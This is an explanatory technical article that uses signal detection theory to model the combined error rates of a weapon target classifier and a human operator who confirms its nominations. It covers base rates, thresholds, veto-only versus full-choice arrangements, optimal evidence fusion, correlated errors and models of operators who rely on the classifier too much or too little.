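# Signal detection models of the combined error rate of a target classifier and a confirming operator

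## How errors are counted when a machine nominates targets and a person confirms them

Some weapon systems pair a computer program, called a *classifier*, with a human *operator*. The classifier labels each object that a sensor picks up as a target or not. Each object labeled a target becomes a *nomination*, which the operator accepts or rejects before anyone fires. Governments point to arrangements like this when they promise to keep people in charge of lethal force. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) quotes the US Department of Defense's demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

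Together, the classifier and the operator can engage something that is not a lawful target or let a real target go. The rates of both errors depend on the classifier and the operator, so testing only one of them cannot determine the combined rates. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions on noisy evidence, can measure both on one scale and calculate how well they should perform together.

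*Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, by Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, traces signal detection theory to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox on electronic receivers for detecting noisy radio signals. According to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*, the psychologist took the idea from wartime radar experts and adapted it to human decisions. The same mathematics therefore applies to a person, a machine, or the two together.

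### Evidence and threshold

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy describes someone on a foggy night who hears footsteps, half sees an outline, and reduces this evidence to a single number for how strongly it suggests that a person is there. The number varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same, because fog, eyes and nerves add noise, but it is higher on average when someone is there.

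The detector combines an object's shape, heat and movement, as measured by a sensor, into one score. The scores of real targets form a bell curve, and the scores of all other objects form a second bell curve lower on the scale. The curves overlap, so a farm truck under a tarpaulin may score higher than a missile launcher half hidden by trees. The detector labels an object a target if its score is above a chosen threshold, called the *criterion*. Because of the overlap, no criterion can prevent both missed targets and false alarms.

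There are four possible outcomes. A real target above the criterion is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A civilian or friendly object above the criterion is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of real targets that the detector labels targets, and the *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of civilian or friendly objects that it labels targets. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F.

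*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through an example in which non-target scores have a mean of 0, target scores have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the criterion at 0.5, 93.32% of targets (the hit rate) and 30.85% of non-targets (the false alarm rate) score above it. Raising the criterion to 1.5 lowers these rates to 69.15% and 6.68%. This makes the detector stricter but does not change how well it tells targets from non-targets.

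Two formulas separate those two things:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. The *sensitivity*, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. In the example, z(0.9332) = 1.5 and z(0.3085) = −0.5, so d' is 2.0. The quantity c is the position of the criterion relative to the point where the curves cross. Negative values mean a lenient detector and positive values a strict one. In the example, c is −0.5 for the first criterion and +0.5 for the second, and d' is 2.0 for both.

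The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate for every possible criterion. Changing the criterion only moves a detector with a fixed d' along its curve. Comparing two detectors by their hit rates, or even by both rates at one setting each, is therefore unsafe, since one may simply have a more lenient criterion. A better detector has a curve nearer the top left corner, with more hits at every false alarm rate.

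According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the criterion only if both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. They add that the equal spread is often doubtful and cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers. This matters more for the operator than for the classifier. A classifier usually produces a numerical score, so engineers can trace its whole ROC curve. An operator who only confirms or rejects supplies a single point, so the analyst has to assume the shape of the curve.

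The theory also treats each object as either a signal or not a signal. Parasuraman and colleagues object that outside the laboratory the definition of a signal often shifts with context and time. For instance, when the surrounding sky is busy, air traffic controllers will often act on two aircraft that are still further apart than the legal minimum. In war, the status of a building or a vehicle can also change depending on how someone uses it that day. The calculations below leave out these shifts and treat each object's status as fixed.

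Where should the criterion go? Landy derives the answer for an observer who wants the best average outcome. The observer should label an object a target when its score is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target, where

β = (non-targets / targets) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and each cost is the difference in value between the right and the wrong answer. Rare targets push β up, and so do costly false alarms. Airport baggage screeners have the two pulling against each other, because bombs are very rare but missing one is a disaster. Landy adds that people set their criterion badly when one state of the world is much more common than the other, which is the normal condition in a search for military targets among civilian objects.

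### One thousand objects, fifty targets

Suppose a sensor covers an area with 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets and 950 are civilian. The *base rate*, the share of objects that are targets, is 5%. The classifier has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, which gives it a d' of 2.56. The operator, working without the classifier, has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, which gives a d' of 1.68. Both have a c of zero, so neither is biased toward answering "target" or "civilian".

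The classifier labels nine out of ten objects of each kind correctly, so it nominates 45 of the 50 targets and 95 of the 950 civilian objects. If every nomination led to an engagement, 95 of the 140 engagements would hit civilian objects. This fraction, here 68%, is the *wrong share of engagements*.

The share of wrong nominations is high because there are nineteen civilian objects for every target, so the 10% of civilian objects that the classifier labels as targets outnumber the 90% of targets that it labels correctly. Before any labelling, the odds that a given object is a target are 1 to 19. The classifier is nine times as likely to apply the "target" label to a real target as to a civilian object (0.90 against 0.10), so the label raises the odds to 9 to 19. For a nominated object to be as likely to be a target as not, the classifier would have to be nineteen times as likely to apply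 the label to a target as to a civilian object.

The share of a classifier's flags that are wrong depends on how common targets are. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated subway baggage checks in which 30 of every 100 images contained a forbidden item. The simulated aid had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so for every 100 images it would flag 27 real items and 7 harmless bags, and about 21% of its flags would be wrong. If only 1% of objects were targets, 92% of its flags would be wrong, although its hit rate, false alarm rate and d' would be the same. A test report that gives only those three measures, or only the percentage of correct labels on a balanced set of images, omits how common targets will be in use, which is the figure a reader most needs to predict the share of wrong flags.

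Engineers could make the classifier stricter. If all errors count equally, Landy's formula gives a β of 19, which corresponds to a c of 1.15. The classifier would then nominate about 28 targets and 7 civilian objects. It would make about 30 errors instead of 100, and the share of nominations that were wrong would fall to 21%, but it would miss 22 of the 50 targets. A commander might not accept that trade, and the usual alternative is to keep the lenient classifier and have a person confirm its nominations.

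### Veto-only and full choice

In a *veto-only arrangement*, the operator can reject nominations but cannot add targets the classifier missed. In a *full-choice arrangement*, the operator judges every object and can both reject nominations and add targets.

The literature covers both operators who judge every object and operators who see only the machine's nominations, and it is easy to misapply a result for one to the other. The older work on people and alarms starts from what Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, call the alerted monitor, a person in a cockpit or a power plant control room whom an automatic system supports with alerts. Douer and Meyer model a weapon whose operator must approve or may abort an engagement, but can also engage an object that the machine classified as noise. Zhou tested both arrangements. In one mode the aid displayed "Danger" or "Safe"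 and the screener judged every image, while in the other the system hid the "Safe" images and the screener rechecked only the flagged ones. Zhou left the second mode out of the sensitivity analysis, reasoning that hiding images changes the set of decisions the operator faces and makes the modes not directly comparable.

The mathematics of the veto-only arrangement is short. Two *conditional confirmation rates* matter: the probability that the operator confirms a correct nomination, q(T), and the probability that the operator confirms a false one, q(F). Then

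H of the pair = H of the classifier × q(T)

F of the pair = F of the classifier × q(F)

Neither q can exceed 1, so the operator can lower the classifier's hit rate and false alarm rate but never raise them. Each real target that the operator wrongly rejects lowers the hit rate, and the operator cannot recover the five targets that the classifier missed in the example. The wrong share falls as long as the operator confirms correct nominations at a higher rate than false ones.

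The guarantee holds only while the classifier's threshold stays where it was, and engineers may be tempted to loosen it because a person checks the nominations. Radiologists deliberately work this way. Stanislaw and Todorov report that researchers traced some of the disagreement between readers of the same X-ray to their different criteria, and that radiologists were then told to go through all images leniently and re-examine the positive ones strictly. Suppose engineers did the same to the example classifier and let its false alarm rate rise to 0.30. Its hit rate would rise to 0.98, and it would nominate 49 targets and 285 civilian objects. An operator who confirmed 80% of those targets and 20% of those civilian objects would confirm 39 targets and 57 civilian objects. With the original threshold, as the next count shows, the same operator confirms only 19 civilian objects.

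### The first count

If the classifier is at its original setting and the operator's errors are independent of the classifier's, the operator confirms 80% of the real targets and 20% of the civilian objects among the nominations, the same rates as when working alone on all objects. The operator therefore confirms 36 of the 45 correct nominations and 19 of the 95 false ones, so 19 of the 55 confirmed nominations, or about 35%, are wrong. Confirmation multiplies the odds that a nomination is correct by a further factor of four (0.80 against 0.20), from 9 to 19 to 36 to 19. *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (Balayla, 2020) gives a general formula of the same form for a patient who tests positive several times in a row. It multiplies the tests' hit rates together, multiplies their false alarm rates together, and weights the two products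 by the base rate.

The performance of an operator and classifier working together can be compared with three benchmarks: the operator alone, the classifier alone, and the *optimal combination*, which is the best joint sensitivity that the information available to the two allows. Comparison with the operator alone shows whether the classifier helps the operator, and comparison with the classifier alone shows whether the operator adds anything. The optimal combination needs its own formula, but simple counting is enough for the other two benchmarks.

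| Who decides | Targets engaged (of 50) | Civilian objects engaged (of 950) | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator alone | 40 | 190 | 83% |
| Classifier alone | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| Classifier, then operator's veto, independent errors | 36 | 19 | 35% |
| Classifier alone, stricter threshold | 35 | 19 | 35% |
| Full choice, engage if either party labels it a target | 49 | 266 | 84% |

The last row shows a deliberately bad policy, included because full choice permits it. An operator who can add targets can also add false alarms, and the pair can then make nearly three times as many as the classifier alone.

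The fourth row weakens the case for confirmation. Under the equal-spread assumption, a classifier with its threshold set to nominate only 19 civilian objects still finds about 35 targets, one fewer than the pair. So nearly all of the drop in the wrong share from 68% to 35% comes from a stricter combined threshold, and hardly any from the operator's extra information. The pair's sensitivity (d') is 2.64, against 2.56 for the classifier. Comparing a pair with a classifier at one fixed setting therefore overstates the pair's advantage. A simple veto also loses information, because a yes or no from each party doesn't show how sure either of them was.

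### Why independence may fail

The figure of 19 civilian objects assumes that the operator rejects 80% of false nominations. That rate comes from the operator's record on all civilian objects and was not measured on false nominations. The 95 false nominations are the civilian objects that looked most like targets to the classifier, not a random sample. If they also look like targets to a person, the operator will confirm more than a fifth of them. If q(F) is 0.60 instead of 0.20 and everything else stays the same, the operator confirms 57 civilian objects. These make up 61% of confirmed nominations, not far below the 68% with no operator.

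Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the machine observe uncorrelated properties of each object, which they say may hold when, for example, one uses optical signatures and the other electromagnetic ones. The assumption is much less plausible when the operator looks at the same video frame that the classifier has just processed. The dependence could also help the operator. If the classifier's mistakes were of a kind that a person spots at once, q(F) would be below 0.20.

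Separate sensors would not remove the problem entirely, because the operator also knows that the object is a nomination. About one nomination in three is a target, compared with one object in twenty in the whole area, so a rational operator in Douer and Meyer's model requires less evidence after a "target" label than after a "noise" label. This leniency raises the confirmation rates for both correct and false nominations. If the operator's c moves from 0 to −0.3 while the ability to tell targets from civilian objects stays the same, the operator confirms 87% of the correct nominations and 29% of the false ones. The pair then engages 39 targets and 28 civilian objects, so 42% of the objects engaged are civilian.

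The separate test scores of the classifier and the operator imply the 35% if the two make unrelated errors and the operator's threshold does not change when the machine has already labelled the object. Separate tests cannot check either condition, so someone has to show operators both correct and false nominations and record how often they confirm each kind.

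## The best joint performance the two can reach

The pair in the example reached a d' of 2.64 with a crude procedure. The operator judged each nomination with the same threshold as when working alone, and the pair engaged only what both had labelled a target. The same two parties can do better with procedures that pass more information from the classifier to the operator or make better use of it. The formulas below give the best result each procedure allows. They assume that the operator knows the classifier's error rates exactly and weighs them perfectly, so real operators will usually do worse. Until correlation is added, they also assume that the two parties' errors are unrelated.

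Ha, Fa and da stand for the classifier's hit rate, false alarm rate and d', and Hh, Fh and dh for the human operator's.

### Combining two yes-or-no answers

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, trace two simple rules to a 1964 paper by Pollack and Madans. The pair can engage an object only if both parties label it a target:

H = Ha × Hh and F = Fa × Fh

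or it can engage if at least one of them does:

H = 1 − (1 − Ha)(1 − Hh) and F = 1 − (1 − Fa)(1 − Fh)

In the example, the both-yes rule gives a hit rate of 0.72 and a false alarm rate of 0.02, and the either-yes rule gives 0.98 and 0.28. Both rules have a d' of 2.64, but the first is strict (c = +0.74) and the second is equally lenient (c = −0.74).

That is a little more than the classifier's 2.56, but in a balanced set of 1,000 objects, 500 of them targets, the classifier alone makes 100 errors and either rule makes 150. Both rules put the combined threshold in the wrong place for a balanced set, which adds more errors than the operator's extra information removes.

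To find the right rule, compare how often each pair of answers comes from a target and from a civilian object. The operator and the classifier can produce four combinations:

| Classifier's label | Operator's answer | How many times likelier from a target than from a civilian object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Target | 36 |
| Target | Not a target | 2.25 |
| Not a target | Target | 0.44 |
| Not a target | Not a target | 0.03 |

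The pair should engage when this number exceeds β, the required likelihood ratio from Landy's formula. In a balanced set with equal costs, β is 1, so the pair should engage in the first two rows, which means following the classifier and ignoring the operator. With 5% targets, β is 19 and only the first row qualifies, so the best rule is to engage only when both say yes. This rule makes 33 errors in the example (14 missed targets and 19 civilian objects engaged), compared with 100 for the classifier alone at its original threshold. If a wrongly engaged civilian object counts twice as much as a missed target, β rises to 38 and no row qualifies, so the best policy based only on the two yes/no answers is never to engage.

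Two answers without information about their quality therefore leave little room for improvement. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, an engineering paper on sensors that send their decisions to a central unit, finds that a system of three or more sensors can beat its most reliable member using the decisions alone. If each sensor also sends a few bits about the quality of its decision, the system performs about as well as one that pools the raw data.

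### Letting the label move the operator's threshold

An operator who sees the classifier's label before deciding can do better than vote. Robinson and Sorkin described this in 1985 in their *contingent criterion model*, which Bartlett and McCarley call the standard account of people working with yes-or-no aids. As in Douer and Meyer's model, the operator is more lenient after a "target" label and stricter after a "not a target" label. The pair's rates are then averages over the two cases:

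H = Ha × H(operator after "target") + (1 − Ha) × H(operator after "not a target")

F = Fa × F(operator after "target") + (1 − Fa) × F(operator after "not a target")

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, fixes how far the operator's threshold should move. A label changes the odds that the object is a target, and β has to change by the same factor in the opposite direction:

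β after "target" = β × Fa / Ha

β after "not a target" = β × (1 − Fa) / (1 − Ha)

The operator's criterion is then c = ln β / dh. The online supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the remaining steps. The operator's hit rate is Φ(dh/2 − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−dh/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a z-score back into a proportion.

For the balanced set with equal costs, β starts at 1. After a "target" label, β falls to 0.10/0.90, or one ninth, and the operator's c drops from 0 to −1.31. With this lenient criterion, the operator confirms 98% of the correct nominations and 68% of the false ones. After a "not a target" label, β is 9 and c is +1.31. The operator then identifies 32% of the targets the classifier missed and wrongly identifies as targets 1.6% of the civilian objects the classifier correctly rejected. The pair's hit rate is 0.90 × 0.984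 + 0.10 × 0.321 = 0.918, its false alarm rate is 0.082, and its d' is 2.78.

That figure applies to the full-choice arrangement. In a veto-only arrangement the operator never acts on the "not a target" labels, so the second term of each formula drops out, giving a hit rate of 0.886, a false alarm rate of 0.068 and a d' of 2.70.

Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the best ratio between the operator's two β thresholds depends only on how informative the aid is. In the example, the second β is always 81 times the first. Rarer targets or more serious mistakes raise both values but don't change the ratio. A better operator doesn't change it either, but needs a smaller shift in c to achieve it, since c is ln β divided by dh.

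Meyer and Kuchar also report a general result from distributed detection theory. If every party uses its information optimally, a system whose last decision-maker sees both the evidence and an earlier decision always does at least as well as one that uses a rule to merge the parties' separate decisions. The gain from 2.64 to 2.78 is an example.

### Sharing the evidence itself

If the operator sees only a yes-or-no label, a truck that scores just over the threshold gets the same label as a launcher that scores far above it. If the classifier passes on its score and the operator can weigh it properly, the pair combines its evidence optimally.

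The derivation is short. Measure each party's evidence in standard deviations from the crossing point of its two curves, and weight it by that party's d'. A target then raises the classifier's weighted evidence by da² on average, compared with a civilian object, and the operator's by dh². The weighted sum therefore separates the two kinds of object by dh² + da². Independent noise adds in squares, so the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of dh² + da². Dividing the separation by the standard deviation gives

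d' of the pair = √(dh² + da²)

which is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with the two sensitivities as its sides. In the example it is √(1.68² + 2.56²) = 3.07.

The table compares the procedures on the balanced set of 1,000 objects, with equal costs.

| Procedure | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator alone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 200 |
| Both-yes rule | 0.72 | 0.02 | 2.64 | 150 |
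| Either-yes rule | 0.98 | 0.28 | 2.64 | 150 |
| Classifier alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 100 |
| Ideal operator, veto-only | 0.89 | 0.07 | 2.70 | 91 |
| Ideal operator, full choice | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.78 | 82 |
| Full sharing of evidence | 0.94 | 0.06 | 3.07 | 63 |

A perfect veto-only operator removes nine of the classifier's 100 errors. Full sharing removes 37, but it requires an interface that shows the classifier's scores and an operator who can combine them correctly with their own impression of the image.

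Meyer and Kuchar looked for a quick way to estimate the ceiling for a yes-or-no aid. They computed the best joint d' for many combinations of sensitivities, adjusting the aid's threshold each time to suit the pair, and fitted a formula to the results:

d' of the pair ≈ √(dh² + da² − 0.3 × dh × da)

The last term is the performance lost because the classifier gives only a yes-or-no label. The formula is an approximation fitted to the computed values, and it accounts for 99.7% of their variance. For the example, it gives 2.85, while the exact figure is 2.78. It is also slightly high for one of Meyer and Kuchar's cases, an aid with a d' of 2 and a person with a d' of 1, where it gives 2.10 and they computed about 2.06.

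When the classifier is much better than the operator, the operator adds almost nothing. Meyer and Kuchar found the largest gains where the two parties are about equally good. Two detectors with a d' of 1 reach about 1.3 together, while an aid with a d' of 0.5 raises a person with a d' of 1 only to about 1.08. The example classifier has a d' of 2.56 and would reach 3.33 with an equally good operator. With an operator whose d' is 1, who recognises 69% of targets and mistakes 31% of civilian objects for targets, it would reach only 2.58. Because the gain is so small when their abilities differ, a small error in how far the operator trusts the classifier can cancel it.

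The case for having an operator check a classifier's decisions weakens as classifiers improve and operators stay the same. The most that a perfect operator could contribute shrinks towards zero, unless the operator has information that the classifier lacks.

### When both parties see the same thing

Everything so far assumed independent evidence. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, showed that the performance of an ideal group depends on the correlation between its members' observations as well as on how many members there are and how sensitive each is. For two detectors with normally distributed evidence, let r be the correlation between the operator's evidence and the classifier's among objects of the same kind. Under full sharing,

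d'² = (dh² + da² − 2r × dh × da) / (1 − r²)

When r = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. When r = 0.5, which is not extreme for two parties looking at the same video frame, the best joint performance in the example falls from 3.07 to 2.60. The classifier alone reaches 2.56, so even perfectly combining all the evidence gains only 0.04. An operator who sees only the classifier's label can add no more than that.

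The gain disappears when r equals the ratio of the smaller sensitivity to the larger, here 1.68/2.56, or 0.66. The operator's evidence is then a noisier copy of the classifier's, and its best weight is zero. Above 0.66 the formula gives a gain again, with a joint d' of 2.94 at r = 0.9, because the ideal rule gives the operator's evidence a negative weight. The rule uses that evidence to estimate the noise both parties share and subtracts it from the classifier's score. Nobody would build a confirmation step this way, and it would require very exact knowledge of r. For practical purposes, an operator whose evidence overlaps this much with the classifier's adds nothing.

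An operator who ignores the overlap can make the pair perform worse than the classifier alone. If r is 0.5 and the operator weights the two pieces of evidence as if they were independent, the joint d' is 2.54, slightly below the classifier's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the same kind of penalty in a more general model of a person who neglects correlation. As the overlap grows, the range of machine abilities for which the pair beats both of its members narrows from both ends, because a weak machine lowers the person's performance and a strong one does better alone.

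In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that above a critical *error correlation*, no rule based on the two parties' answers and confidences can beat the better party. Error correlation is the correlation between one party being wrong and the other being wrong. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, they put the critical value at 0.8.

The formula above contradicts this. In their model each party's confidence rises steadily with its evidence, so anyone who sees the confidence can recover the evidence, and rules based on confidence include full sharing. For two equally sensitive detectors the formula reduces to

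d' of the pair = d' × √(2 / (1 + r))

and this is larger than d' for every r below 1. Two such detectors always gain something unless their evidence is identical. Their proof compares choosing between the parties by confidence, whenever they disagree, with always siding with the more accurate one. When the two are equally accurate, always siding with one of them is no better than a coin toss in those cases, and picking the more confident one beats a coin toss at any r below 1. For unequal detectors there is a critical correlation, but it is the single point where r equals the ratio of the sensitivities.

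The gain can be very small when errors are highly correlated. For two detectors that are each right 80% of the time, an error correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 0.96, and sharing all the evidence then raises accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired people with image classifiers. The 2,153 pairs below their critical value gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and the 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The theorem is therefore wrong as stated, but its practical warning about highly correlated errors is still sound.

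Reaching the best joint performance also requires knowing r and both sensitivities. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that a decision maker who knows the full joint distribution benefits from any machine signal that is not redundant. They then consider a decision maker who is unsure how closely the machine's output tracks the truth and wants a rule that helps across the whole range they think possible. If the errors of person and machine are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, believing that the machine is at least somewhat informative is enough to guarantee a gain. Positive correlation shrinks the guaranteed gain and has to be offset by a better machine or a worse person. They found that the errors of human forecasters and language models were positively correlated, and that prompting the models to look for what others had missed reduced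 the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Forecasting is very different from target recognition, but an operator whose classifier meets a new theatre, season or type of camouflage also doesn't know how good the classifier currently is.

### Fewest errors and fewest civilians

The operator, whose own d' was 1.68, reached a joint d' of 2.78 with the classifier while confirming 68% of the false nominations. In a balanced set, an object that this classifier labels "target" is nine times as likely to be a target as not. To make the highest share of correct decisions, the operator should therefore reject a nomination only when their own evidence points at least nine to one the other way. An operator with a d' of 1.68 rarely has evidence that strong, so the best policy is to approve nearly every nomination.

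The ideal operator is stricter when targets are rare. With 5% targets and equal costs, β starts at 19, and a "target" label lowers it only to 19/9, or 2.1. The operator's c after the label is +0.44, compared with −1.31 when targets are more common. The ideal operator confirms 65% of correct nominations and 10% of false ones, so the pair engages 29 targets and 9 civilian objects. About a quarter of the pair's engagements are wrong, compared with 68% without an operator.

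An operator who learned the first set of thresholds, say in training with a balanced set of images, and kept using them in this area would confirm 44 of the 45 correct nominations and 64 of the 95 false ones. About 59% of the pair's engagements would then be wrong, even though the operator and the classifier would each have the same d' in both cases.

Letting an ideal operator add targets as well as veto them helped a little in the balanced set, but in this example full choice performs almost the same as veto-only. After a "not a target" label, β is 171, and the ideal operator would pick out about 1% of the five targets that the classifier missed.

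The pair's d' at these thresholds is 2.55, no better than the classifier's 2.56. Meyer and Kuchar define a pair's d' as that of a single detector with the same hit and false alarm rates. Unlike a single detector's d', a pair's d' changes with its thresholds, and this pair's is 2.78 with balanced objects and 2.55 with rare targets. A pair's d' is therefore of little use to a reader without both thresholds.

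Costs affect β, as rarity does. Douer and Meyer note that an organisation may attach a very high cost to classifying a civilian entity as a target. Suppose that engaging one civilian object counts as much as missing ten targets. This weight is arbitrary, but a heavier weight on civilian objects always raises β. After a "target" label β is 21, c is +1.81, and the ideal operator confirms 17% of correct nominations and 0.4% of false ones. The pair engages seven of the 50 targets, and in most such areas it engages no civilian object. The operator rejects about five of every six real targets nominated, because the evidence for them is rarely strong enough to meet so strict a criterion.

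Douer and Meyer's numerical example has 20% targets and treats a false engagement as only two-thirds as bad as a missed target, which gives a β of 2.7. They report that their conclusions about responsibility hold in other settings as long as the same error weights apply to the person and the machine. The confirmation rates in their example would change with the settings. They also allow for designers and operators who value outcomes differently. If engineers set a lenient threshold to avoid missing targets, and the operator cares most about protecting civilians, each will partly undo the other's choice.

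### Setting the classifier's threshold for the pair

So far the classifier has kept its original threshold and only the operator has adjusted. Engineers can change the threshold too. Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that the usual practice of setting it to the value that would be best for the classifier alone does not give the best performance for the pair. In their model, the person and the automatic monitor watch partly correlated noisy channels, and the joint result is very sensitive to how the monitor's threshold and the person's way of checking fit together. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could improve performance a lot by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

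The table shows a test of this point on the example, with 50 targets and 950 civilian objects. Where a person takes part, the operator is ideal and can only veto. The loss is the number of missed targets plus the weighted number of civilian objects engaged. Never engaging anything gives a loss of 50.

| Arrangement | Equal costs: targets / civilian objects engaged | Loss | Civilian objects count ten times: targets / civilian objects engaged | Loss |
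| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original threshold, ideal operator | 29 / 9 | 30 | 7 / 0.4 | 46 |
| Best threshold for the classifier alone, no operator | 28 / 7 | 30 | 11 / 0.4 | 43 |
| The same threshold, ideal operator | 26 / 3 | 27 | 10 / 0.2 | 41 |
| Best threshold for the pair, ideal operator | 31 / 6 | 25 | 16 / 0.5 | 38 |
| Full sharing of evidence | 36 / 6 | 20 | 21 / 0.6 | 34 |

When both kinds of error count equally, the original lenient classifier and an operator who responds optimally do about as well as a strict classifier alone. When errors on civilian objects count ten times as much, the pair does worse than the strict classifier, because the lenient classifier leaves nearly all the strict filtering to the operator, who is the poorer detector.

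The best threshold for the pair lies between the original setting and the classifier's own optimum. When the two kinds of error are weighted equally, the classifier alone does best with a c of 1.15, and the pair does best when the classifier's c is about 0.7. With the ten-to-one weighting, these values are 2.05 and 1.4. The classifier should be somewhat more lenient when a competent person checks its nominations, since the operator can still remove the false ones. This supports the radiologists' practice of a lenient first pass, but lowering c all the way to 0 loses the benefit.

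The gains from tuning are modest here. Moving from the classifier's own best setting to the pair's best cuts the loss from 27 to 25 with equal costs and from 41 to 38 with the heavier weight. Tuning also reduces the operator's workload, as Sorkin and Woods expected. The operator has to check 140 nominations at the original threshold but only about 59 at the pair's best setting for equal costs. These figures leave out fatigue and haste, which would increase the advantage of the shorter list.

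The right-hand columns are less reliable than the left-hand ones because they depend on false alarm rates of a few in a thousand or lower. These rates lie far out in the tails of the bell curves, where a small departure from the assumed shape changes the count severalfold. The right-hand columns also depend on the operator being able to hold a very strict threshold steadily.

Some systems divide the work by giving the classifier two thresholds, as Muric and Minton (2026) do in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. The classifier accepts cases above the upper threshold and rejects those below the lower one without review, and a person judges only the cases in between. They show that when reviewing time is limited and the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the person should see the cases whose probability is closest to one half.

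Applied to weapons, this scheme would let the classifier engage the targets it is most confident about without confirmation, which a confirmation step is meant to prevent. The mathematics also assumes a reviewer who never errs, so sending more cases for review can only reduce mistakes. The operator in the example mislabels one object in five when working alone, so having that operator review a case on which the classifier is already more reliable may make an error more likely.

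## Models of operators who combine the two judgments badly

An ideal operator raises the example classifier's d' from 2.56 to 2.78, but only by knowing the classifier's error rates and moving the threshold by exactly the amount given by Bayes' theorem. Psychologists have proposed simpler models of what people do instead. Most of these models predict a lower d' for the pair, and under some of them the pair does worse than the classifier alone.

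### Deferring at random

Suppose the pair adopts any answer that operator and classifier share, and a coin settles every disagreement. Bartlett and McCarley take this *coin-flip model* from work by Bahrami and colleagues on pairs of people. The pair's rates are then the averages of the two parties' rates:

H = (Ha + Hh) / 2 and F = (Fa + Fh) / 2

In the example these are 0.85 and 0.15, which gives a d' of 2.07.

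A less wasteful version lets the operator follow the classifier with a probability R equal to its reliability, here 0.90, and rely on their own judgment the rest of the time:

H = R × Ha + (1 − R) × Hh and F = R × Fa + (1 − R) × Fh

This model is called *probability matching*, after a habit people show in repeated choices. People who know that one option wins nine times in ten tend to pick it about nine times in ten, although always picking it would win more often. Under this model, the example pair has a hit rate of 0.89, a false alarm rate of 0.11 and a d' of 2.45.

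In the *best-decides model*, the operator knows which party is more sensitive and always adopts that party's judgment, so the pair's d' is the larger of their two d' values, 2.56. If the classifier is more sensitive, the operator therefore confirms every nomination.

On the balanced set of 1,000 objects, with 500 targets, the coin-flip pair makes 150 errors, the probability-matching pair 110 and the best-decides pair 100. The totals differ because the pairs settle disagreements differently. The classifier is right and the operator wrong on 18% of objects (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse holds on 8%. They therefore disagree on 26% of objects, and the classifier is right in 69% of those cases. Always following the classifier settles the disagreement correctly on 18% of all objects, compared with 17% for probability matching and 13% for a coin flip.

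An operator who chooses at random between their own judgment and the classifier's can do no better than one who always defers to the classifier, because choosing at random ignores how strong the operator's own evidence is, and only 31% of the resulting overrides are right. The same result holds for any pair of thresholds. Random mixing puts the combined performance on the straight line between the operator's and the classifier's points on the ROC plot, and that line runs beneath the better party's curve because the curve bows outward.

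A confirmation step does very little when the operator defers at random. An operator who can only veto nominations, and who matches probabilities, confirms 98% of correct nominations and 92% of false ones. In the area with 50 targets and 950 civilian objects, the classifier and operator together engage 44 targets and 87 civilian objects, compared with 45 and 95 without an operator.

Weighing the evidence badly costs much less than deferring at random, provided the classifier passes on its score. Bartlett and McCarley include a model in which the operator gives both parties' evidence equal weight whatever their abilities:

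d' of the pair = (dh + da) / √2

Equal weighting gives a combined d' of 3.00 in the example, against 3.07 for the best weights. It does worse than the better of the two alone only when the weaker d' is less than about 41% of the stronger one. An operator with a d' of 1 would be just under that limit and would lower the pair's combined d' to 2.52.

### A threshold that moves too little

The most common account keeps the contingent criterion model but assumes that the operator shifts the threshold too little after each label, though in the right direction. Meyer and Kuchar connect this to "sluggish beta", a much older finding in psychology that people adjust their thresholds too little to base rates and payoffs.

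They measure the size of the shift with a ratio that describes how much trust the operator places in the aid:

trust ratio = (ln β after "target" − ln β after "not a target") / (the same difference for an ideal operator)

A ratio of 1 is the trust that the aid deserves. Lower values mean under-reliance, and higher values mean over-reliance.

In the balanced set, the ideal operator moves β to 1/9 after a "target" label and to 9 after the opposite label. An operator with a trust ratio of 0.5 moves it only to 1/3 and 3, as if the classifier were right 75% of the time instead of 90%. This operator confirms 93% of correct nominations and 43% of false ones. The operator also catches 57% of the targets that the classifier missed, but wrongly adds 7% of the civilian objects that the classifier had correctly passed over. The pair has a d' of 2.53 and makes 103 errors, three more than the classifier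 alone.

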